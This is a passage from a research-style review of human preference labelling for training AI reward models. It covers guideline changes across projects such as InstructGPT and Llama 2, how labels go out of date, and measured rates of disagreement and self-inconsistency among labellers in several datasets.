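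The 2020 project apparently did not reuse the labels from 2019. Its first reward model learned from 10,790 comparisons. About half compared a human-written summary with one from the project's own first summarization model, and the rest compared two of that model's summaries. Stiennon and colleagues made their procedures more rigorous over time, but they trained every reward model on all the labels the project had collected so far, including those made under the earlier, looser procedures.

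The researchers also tested for rater drift. Most batches included comparisons between an unchanging model's output and human-written summaries, and the researchers tracked how often labellers preferred one to the other. A trend would have suggested that the labellers' criteria were shifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This result counts against the idea that standards always drift. However, the test could miss two shifts that cancel out, such as labellers becoming stricter about accuracy but more tolerant of awkward prose. The result also comes from a single, closely supervised project.

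Labels that labellers had marked as low-confidence still improved the reward model, and excluding labellers who often disagreed with the others brought no benefit. These results fit the theory of random errors, but the project did not test labels that follow a reversed rule.

### InstructGPT's two orders of priority, 2022

Two years later OpenAI applied the method to requests of many kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI screened a team of about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers measured how often these answers matched the researchers' own, with 75% agreement as a flexible cutoff for each task. The researchers also graded the responses candidates wrote to delicate prompts, and asked them to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt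 able to recognise offensive speech, before making a subjective final choice.

The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening selected for agreement with the researchers but, at least on this measure, did not make labellers more uniform. Reward models trained on data from some of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

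The instructions changed during the project as the researchers gave feedback, fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. The biggest difference was that labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those. In the evaluations, labellers could still prefer a more helpful response, but only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. A labeller comparing a fuller answer to a medical question with a more accurate one could therefore correctly choose the fuller answer for the training data and the more accurate one in the evaluation.

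The researchers knew about this mismatch but did not relabel the training data to match the evaluation. Teaching the model when to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. The two orders of priority probably lead to the same choice on most everyday requests. But GPT-3 was not trained on preference labels, so the comparison does not show how much better InstructGPT would have been with labels that followed the final priorities.

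OpenAI also stopped asking labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guesswork about how someone might use the text. It asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. OpenAI used the answers to evaluate the models, so the change did not reverse any preference labels.

The appendix on labelling instructions does not state how many comparisons were made under each version or whether anyone revisited the early ones. All nineteen labellers who answered a survey about the work agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is evidence that the instructions were good, but people can find every version of a rule clear even when the rule changes between versions.

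### Llama 2's weekly batches, 2023

During Meta's work on Llama 2, the responses that labellers compared changed more visibly than the labelling instructions. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Labellers marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons of responses from the latest version of the model to keep the reward model accurate.

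As the models improved, labellers put a growing share of the comparisons in the "negligibly better" category, because both responses were now often good. The reward models also predicted labellers' choices less accurately on these pairs. The table shows how often each of Meta's two final reward models agreed with the labellers on the type of test data it was built to judge.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
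|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

A shift towards near-ties can look like a fall in quality. If a test set contained equal numbers of pairs from the top and bottom rows, the helpfulness model would match 67.7% of the labels. If the bottom row's share rose to 80%, the same model would match only 59.9%, even if nobody's standards had changed. A developer who sees agreement or accuracy decline over successive batches therefore has to compare pairs of similar difficulty before blaming the labellers.

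Meta kept its old labels and trained the final helpfulness model on all the project's helpfulness comparisons, together with a sample of its safety data and public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The public labels came from other companies' models and instructions. Meta had first used them while waiting for its own data, and kept them because it saw no sign that they did harm and hoped that more varied data would make the reward model harder to exploit. This is evidence that labels made to different standards can be used together, but it is based on average accuracy, which could hide damage where the standards conflict.

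Meta did exclude one group of labels, the safety comparisons in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also find the safer response better. It could identify these comparisons because labellers had separately marked which responses were safe. A developer can use the same method after a change of rules, provided that each row of the data includes the property the new rule depends on.

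Discarding older material can also do harm. Meta trained the third version of its Llama 2 chat model only on the best responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then trained later versions on the best responses from all earlier ones. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures. The case is only indirect evidence about old preference labels, because the material was model responses selected by a reward model.

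### Changes to safety rules since 2024

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe outdated safety data as a general problem that can arise when guidelines change to keep up with more capable models or new user behaviour. They assume that a chatbot's developer periodically retrains it to follow an updated specification. One part of the specification defines which requests are unsafe, and another determines whether the model should refuse curtly, decline with sympathy or comply. Moving a type of request from one category to another can reverse the correct label for every comparison involving that type of request.

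Mu and colleagues explain that labellers fall back on their own preferences when instructions are incomplete, and that fixing the problem often means relabelling or collecting new data. In their example, labellers ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm, and some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" describes relabelling preference data after a policy change as expensive and time-consuming, but its introduction gives no cost figure. The paper proposes an alternative, in which a language model checks each response against written rules during training, so the researchers had a reason to stress the drawbacks of human labels. They still labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the instructions for the model that does the checking. After a change of policy, a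 developer would edit the rules and recheck a set of this size instead of relabelling a whole preference dataset.

Companies have changed their standards publicly. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024, and said it intended to use the document as guidance for the people who supply human feedback. It has revised the document several times, most heavily in February 2025. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI also moved from refusals to "safe completions". Instead of training the model to comply or refuse depending on whether a request is harmful, OpenAI trained it to keep the response itself safe, so it can give a partial or general answer to a risky question. An old label that ranks a flat refusal above a careful general answer may be wrong under this standard. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution for its Claude models,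 which had been a list of principles, with a long document that explains its reasons.

A published specification shows that a standard changed and when. Outsiders cannot tell from it which older preference labels a company still uses, or how many conflict with the new text. The company may have deleted the conflicting labels, outweighed them with new ones or left them unchanged.

Raters have described changes that companies don't announce. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could no longer skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't understand. In September 2025 raters for Google's models told the Guardian that they were given less time for each task than before. Both changes could alter the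 labels without altering the definition of a good response, the first by bringing in less informed judgments and the second by encouraging shortcuts.

Press interviews with raters are valuable because raters did the work and have no product to defend. But people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. Raters also see only a small part of a project, so they can report that a rule changed but are unlikely to know whether engineers later filtered the labels or whether the trained model behaved differently.

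### Updates, modifications and versions

In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) collected advice from more than 30 experienced project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. They distinguish two kinds of change to labelling guidelines. An update adds an explanation or example consistent with the existing rules, so earlier labels remain valid. A modification alters or contradicts a rule, so someone has to correct or discard the labels that depended on it. Because of the cost, they advise getting explicit approval for a modification from everyone responsible for the project.

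It can be hard to tell which kind a change is. If OpenAI had added a note that hotline numbers must work in the user's country, the note would have invalidated the labels of everyone who had favoured the US number, even though it would have looked like an update because no earlier rule contradicted it. Whether a change is an update therefore depends on both the old text and how labellers understood it. A manager can find out by having current labellers judge a sample of old items again.

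Some modifications require no new judgments. Stollenwerk (2023), in *Text Annotation Handbook*, a guide written for a Swedish project, warns that a late change to the guidelines means correcting all the earlier data. He makes an exception for dropping a category or merging it with another, because a program can convert the old labels. Applied to preference data, the distinctions look like this:

| Change to the instructions | What happens to old comparisons |
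|---|---|
| A new example illustrates an existing rule | They remain valid if labellers had understood the rule |
| "Slightly better" and "negligibly better" become one rating | A program converts them |
| Truthfulness moves above helpfulness | People must judge the pairs on which the two conflict again |
| A new rule penalises padding | People must judge pairs that differ in padding again |

The last two rows are the difficult ones, because a record of only which response won does not show why it won. Tseng and colleagues recommend that managers give every version of the guidelines an effective date and announce changes in writing. They also recommend keeping a written record of answers to labellers' questions, so that managers can trace later changes in the labels to changes in guidance. This matters for projects like OpenAI's summarisation work, where labellers received guidance in a chat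 room and on video calls, because an answer given there can change how people label without changing the guidelines document.

Dates alone cannot establish which instructions a labeller followed if some labellers keep working from an old copy. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (Greene, 2021), a scorecard written at the software company Adobe for comparing labelling companies, gives top marks to vendors that store the version number of the instructions with each label. The vendor should also record who gave the label, when, and any earlier answers that person gave on the same item. Greene favours semantic versioning for the instructions, a software convention in which a change to the first part of the version number means the new version is incompatible with the old one. A move from version 1.3 to 1.4 could then mark an update, and a move to 2.0 a modification.

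The Bloomberg managers accept either correcting or removing bad labels, but Greene considers it unacceptable for a vendor to discard flawed data instead of correcting it, because removal can bias the remaining data. If a developer deleted every old comparison about drug doses, the reward model would have no examples on that subject until the developer added new ones. Both documents are based on professional experience, and neither includes a measurement of how its advice affects a trained model.

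A version number identifies the rules in force when someone made a label, but not the rule that decided it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes recording that too. Labellers select the guidelines that apply to a text without seeing the final categories, and a predefined table converts their selections into a category. If researchers later want different categories based on the same guidelines, they can change the table and keep the labellers' selections.

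In one test, four people used 12 guidelines to sort sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. One pair used the ordinary method, and the other recorded which guidelines applied. The pair that recorded guidelines agreed slightly less on the final categories, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 against 0.54 for the ordinary method on the first 100 sentences, and 0.58 against 0.62 on the next 100. They agreed much less on which guidelines applied, with values of 0.29 and 0.39. Two people can therefore give the same label for different reasons, and a change to one guideline might invalidate one person's label but not the other's.

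The ordinary pair also reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on, and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Rater drift could begin this way. The pair's judgments may still have followed the rules they had learned, but nobody can check that without a record.

Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for the ordinary method. At those speeds, a project that expects one rule change would save time by labelling everything the ordinary way and then relabelling it all, which takes 120 minutes. With two changes, the ordinary method takes 180 minutes, and recording guidelines could be faster if each change affects only a few items. These figures come from four people and one task, so they give only a rough idea of the time needed for preference labels.

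Ruggeri and colleagues assume that the guidelines stay fixed during labelling, so their study does not test what happens when a rule changes. If a company reversed its rule on drug doses, it could search for the comparisons that the old rule had decided and send only those back to labellers. This search would not work for an entirely new rule. If the company's guidelines had never mentioned padding, for example, it would have no record of where labellers had favoured padded answers, and someone would have to look through the pairs again.

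## How often labellers disagree with each other and with themselves

Labellers often disagree with each other and with themselves in the few datasets that contain repeated judgments of the same item. But the published rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a disagreement and as the same item, and some of the best-known rates turn out to be lower when examined closely.

### Splits between labellers

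The major public preference datasets either have one labeller per item or merge several labels into one, as Xu and colleagues note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. *Diverging Preferences* studies two datasets whose makers agreed to release the individual labels. In MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, labellers picked the better response or declared a tie, and marked their choice as significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* treats a one-point gap between a person's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. It also restores the pairs that HelpSteer2's original release left out because labellers disagreed so strongly.

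A pair counted as diverging if labellers preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged, as mentioned earlier, and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs did. A stricter count includes only pairs where at least one labeller significantly preferred one response and another significantly preferred the other. It gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large reversals more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

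The share of split pairs also depends on the number of labels per pair. If every labeller has an 80% chance of preferring response A, two labels conflict 32% of the time, but four labels include at least one vote for each side 59% of the time. A dataset with more labels per pair will therefore have a larger share of split pairs, even if its pairs are no more divisive.

To find out why labellers differed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then separately assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa just under 0.6). The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

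| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
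| Refusals | One response complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

One unclear task in HelpSteer2 asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a database program. One response described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In the style example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses had 356 and 53 words. In the refusal example, a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response declined while the other complied. In the error example, a response to a number theory question recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers that does not solve the problem. A labeller who doesn't know the mathematics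 could easily miss the mistake.

Companies also revise their rules on length and refusals, so many of the labels in these splits could go out of date.

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than labellers' errors, because factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Xu and colleagues cite it for the claim that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation errors, such as misread instructions or misplaced clicks. The evidence does not support such a firm figure. The researchers classified only pairs on which labellers disagreed, so nobody knows how often pairs on which everyone agreed also differed in length or format. Almost any two responses differ in some way that could divide people, and finding such a difference does not rule out a careless click. Their list of causes has no category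 for careless clicks, since its "errors" class covers faulty responses. A better test would ask the same labellers again, because someone who consistently prefers short answers should choose the short one both times.

### Disagreement under two task formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in two formats. In one, the students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two responses together, picked the better one or neither, and marked whether it was a little or much better. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

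Overall agreement was similar in both formats. Two students reached the same verdict (A, B or neither) on 59% of items when they compared responses directly (kappa 0.40), and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out the verdicts from separate scores (kappa 0.38). The study found no sign that comparisons produce more reliable data than ratings, though developers often assume they do.

However, the students mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' labels were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The overlap between the sets of ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item.

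That conclusion may be too strong. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by a little over 0.1, so some items do seem harder than others. With only two labels per item, a large gap may also be due to chance. Nobody did the same format twice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. The list of ambiguous items might also have changed if the students had scored the responses again.

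In the study, a student's direct choice agreed with the choice implied by their own scores on 60% of items, while two students who compared responses directly agreed on 59%. The difference in kappa was larger, 0.50 against 0.40. Much of the apparent difference between people may therefore be variation within each person, combined with the effect of the format. The formula of Saravanan and colleagues subtracts self-contradiction from disagreement, which would leave almost nothing to attribute to lasting differences between students. But the formula assumes that people answer the same two-way question both times.

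Dsouza and Kovatchev also used small language models as labellers. The models mostly agreed with each other more than the students did, with kappas of about 0.75 or higher for one labelling method. The models disagreed on almost none of the items that divided the students. Dsouza and Kovatchev write that disagreement depends on the choice of annotators, by which they mean the choice between people and models. They did not test whether a different group of people would have disagreed on the same items.

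### When people would accept more than one answer

Some disagreements arise because the interface makes labellers choose between answers they would all accept. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Labellers who had to choose between the two dates could look divided even if each considered both defensible.

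Chua and colleagues let their 20 Malaysian participants accept any number of the three responses to a prompt. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases, exactly one in 90, and none in six. The researchers then chose the response that the most people accepted as the winner for each prompt, as a developer would when reducing votes to a single label. The table compares the responses in positions A, B and C.

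| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts won | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts on which at least two of three people accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Acceptances lost because another response won | 30% | 55% | 80% |

A looks much better than C in the first row and only slightly better in the second. Ties exaggerate the difference, because in 44 of the 107 prompts two or more responses tied for first place and an arbitrary rule picked the winner. On a prompt about the use of Malay in private companies, all three participants accepted a practical response about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. A single-winner label would have kept only the practical response.

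Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had at least two responses with majority support. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more with majority support. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted responses, and is weak evidence that particular alternatives had organised support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some explain what the losing response contributed.

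The study also did not ask people to rank the responses, and a person can accept two responses but still clearly prefer one. Its results show that a losing response may be good, but they do not show that a forced choice between two good responses would be arbitrary.

### Similar prompts and different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numerical score hidden. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each turn. The harm ratings in *PluriHarms* (2026) come from people in the United States, who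 judged prompts without seeing any responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. They set the threshold for treating prompts as similar at 0.90 for PRISM, and lowered it to 0.70 for PluriHarms because nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, roughly the standard deviation of such differences.

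| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings examined | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Median person's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Both percentages are imperfect measures of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. The other 71 include different responses to the same prompt, which a consistent person may well score differently. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for identical responses only among the pairs they had already found inconsistent, so there is no inconsistency rate for identical responses alone.

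The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. The average difference is 23.7 points, but only 19.9% of pairs are inconsistent, meaning that they differ by 15 points or more. Those pairs would have to differ by more than 60 points on average to produce the overall figure, yet the 44 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differ by an average of 35. An appendix reports a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and some figures in the table may come from that pool. PRISM participants rated several responses to every prompt, so a pool selected by prompt similarity probably contains many pairs of different responses from the same screen.

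The PluriHarms analysis covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these four, one prompt asked about a school's records of grades and the other about its records of pupils' personal details. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 ratings counted as inconsistent came from people who made a sensible distinction, scoring the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

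The other three pairs are a better test, since each pair makes the same request in different words. On these, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Wording can change individuals' scores without changing the average. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Collecting more labels would even out the individual differences but would not remove the shift in the average. However, a single researcher decided which prompts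 were equivalent, and some people may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues offer two main explanations for inconsistency, both from older research on surveys and choices. The first is non-attitudes, which are answers with no real opinion behind them. They interpret the three scores for the "Hello" exchange this way. Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, when he found that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. The second is constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, people may choose option A over option B but then score B higher, because scoring draws attention to different features.

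Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude a label that reflects a non-attitude, or reduce its weight, because it carries no information about the person's values. They accept that a developer can reasonably train on a constructed preference, which carries some information, for example by treating a person who picks A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A.

To see which explanation applied, they narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and classified each one.

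| Explanation | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 89 and 15 for an accurate answer about the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

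The 57% is a share of cases selected because their scores conflicted, so it does not mean that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores, so the classification is an interpretation.

They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the conflicts over subjective questions, values or writing tasks. They present this link between content and explanation as support for their categories, but it largely results from their having used the type of content to classify the conflicts. They counted conflicts over greetings as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a stable preference about a greeting.

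Other explanations are possible. The same reply can deserve different scores at different points in a conversation, as when "You're welcome!" follows bad advice instead of good. People may also have scored a reply relative to the others on the screen. Kirk and colleagues warn that rating on a slider is demanding and adds noise to each person's scores. The filter did not require any time between ratings, and PRISM often showed two responses from one model side by side, so some people may have rated two copies of a short reply on the same screen. The entire task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average, so most repeated ratings were probably minutes apart.

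### Filtering out inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent people changes the average judgment, which would stay roughly the same if inconsistency were pure noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the participants gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across participants, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. Filtering out the inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts.

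These results rest on a different measure of inconsistency, which uses no repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that person's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a theme can contain both mild and dangerous prompts. Someone who scores a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 will have a large variance, while someone who scores both 100 will have none. People who make such distinctions may therefore be rated less consistent than people who call everything on a sensitive subject harmful.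 That would help explain why "consistent" people gave higher scores.

The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In the appendix's simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They do not explain there how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Drawing from a random half of the participants would have been a useful comparison, because a five-person vote can easily change on a closely divided prompt.

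Even if the filter identifies unstable judgments, nobody has shown that using it improves a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

They also tested whether a person's traits predict the ratio, using the ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors of 97 PluriHarms participants. All the effects were small, and an analysis of PRISM gave a similar result, so a developer could not use such traits to screen out inconsistent labellers in advance. In PluriHarms, about half of the variation that these traits did not explain was between themes, and only about a tenth was between people. The analysis did not include people's knowledge of each subject or their effort, and the ratio's weaknesses also apply to it.

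### The same comparisons after three days

A more direct test is to show people the same pair of responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about the participant, such as interests and recent events. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

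| First choice | Same response preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The test avoids several weaknesses of the PRISM analysis. The question and both responses were the same each time, the interval was known, and the researchers did not select the pairs for inconsistency. The participants also had reason to care about the answers because the questions were their own, yet they failed to repeat nearly a third of their choices.

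A repeat rate of 68% is still compatible with fairly strong preferences. As in the drug-dose example, a person who picks the same response 80% of the time will repeat 68% of their choices. If this were true of every pair, about one label in five would go against the person's usual preference. Not every failure to repeat a choice was a reversal, because the table also counts answers of "about the same" the second time as failures.

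With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way if the comparisons were independent, and it is probably wider because they came from ten people. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The researchers still used only pairs with a "much better" label to test their reward model. People who agree to return may also be more careful than average, and some may have remembered their first answers. Either would make the participants look more consistent than other labellers.

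Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making such checks in ordinary projects by repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which gives only a rough estimate. With 20 repeats, a labeller whose true rate of self-agreement is 68% could score from about 48% to 88%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between two responses.

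The retest after three days measured instability, because the responses were the same, the participants had no new instructions, and few facts or tastes would have changed. Three days is too short to measure a change of standard over years. Suppose a person prefers long answers 80% of the time now and will prefer them 20% of the time in three years. If the preference changed at a steady pace, it would move by less than 0.2 percentage points in three days, while instability alone would make the person contradict 32% of their earlier choices.

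A retest after three years would record both effects. The person in this example would repeat 32% of the original choices, and a developer could use the 68% repeated after three days to estimate how much of the loss was due to instability. Instability moves answers towards long and short responses about equally often when the underlying preference stays the same, whereas a changed standard moves them mostly in one direction. To detect outdated labels, a developer would therefore need old items with known dates, a short-term retest as a baseline, and a count of the changes in each direction.

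## Experiments on what judges know and what motivates them

Developers could manage disagreement and inconsistency more easily if they could predict them. Labellers may disagree because one lacks a fact that another has, or does not care enough to look for it. Psychologists have studied for decades how knowledge and motivation affect judgment, though mostly with lay judges and tasks simpler than comparing two AI responses.

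A developer might want to predict which way a judge leans, how inconsistent the judge is, or whether the judge's labels are out of date. Evidence that a judge's beliefs predict the lean does not show that they predict inconsistency or outdated labels. For example, a labeller who always prefers a refusal to an answer about drug doses leans strongly one way but is perfectly consistent. If the company then reverses its rule, all of that labeller's choices on such pairs become outdated at once.

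### What social psychology predicts

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder proposed that people judge someone's personality trait accurately only if the person does something relevant to the trait and the judge can observe this behaviour, notices it and uses it correctly. The same conditions apply to the number theory question mentioned earlier, where a response recommended a method that does not solve the problem. The mistake is visible, but a labeller who skims may not notice it, and one who doesn't know the mathematics cannot use it. On this account, labellers disagree when only some of them notice a cue and use it correctly. A label can go out of date when a relevant cue becomes available after the label was given.

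In Arie Kruglanski's account, people stop looking for cues because they want a definite answer. He calls this desire the need for closure and argues that it grows under time pressure and fatigue. People with a strong need for closure seize on early information and then hold to their verdict. If labellers behave this way, hurried ones should judge a response by its opening lines and then resist changing their minds.

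In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick described how respondents often "satisfice", giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. They do this more when a question is hard, when they are less able to answer it, and when they have little motivation. Labellers who satisficed by clicking at random would be inconsistent and agree less with each other. If they all saved effort by picking the longer response, they would agree more, and an agreement check would overstate the quality of their labels.

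In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who expect to justify their judgments think more carefully if they do not know what their audience believes. If they do know, they tend to move towards the audience's view. A labeller who has learned how an auditor grades might therefore match the auditor more often without judging the responses any better.

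A judge's standard may also depend on what the judge is thinking about. In *Getting the message*, Mayer, Phillips and Barry (2015) describe a student who sees a softball teammate as a good outfielder when she is concerned with the team, as a worse hitter than herself when she feels insecure, and with fondness when she thinks about their friendship. A labeller might similarly apply one standard while trying to help the user and another while trying to finish a batch. The hypothesis that stressful work changes labellers' preferences is a special case of this. Mayer and colleagues also advise people to consider a judge's competence and bias before accepting a judgment.

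Their article is theoretical and reports no new data. It deals mainly with judgments that people express to the person they are judging, who may object and so teach the judge something. Labellers, however, rarely learn how their labels affected the trained model.

### Beliefs about the system being judged

A labeller judging what a system did may also think about what it would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but if the trained car sometimes swerves, a label that favours the short road could lead it to drive off the cliff.

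One proposed preference model has the same logistic form as Bradley-Terry, but the judge scores each option by how well the agent would do if it then behaved as the judge expects. The best label therefore depends on the agent's ability. A label that was right for a clumsy system could become outdated when the system improves, even if the instructions and the two options stay the same.

Dandekar and colleagues consider a simplified setting in which labels are noise-free and the policy follows all of them. They prove that if the labeller's estimate of the value of one action is wrong by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the return falls by at most ten times the error.

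They also simulated an agent that crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding two cliff squares. The agent sometimes acted at random, and a simulated labeller assumed a rate for these random actions. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better.

| Labeller assumes random actions | Agent never acts at random | 10% of the time | 30% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
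| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% of the time | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% of the time | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

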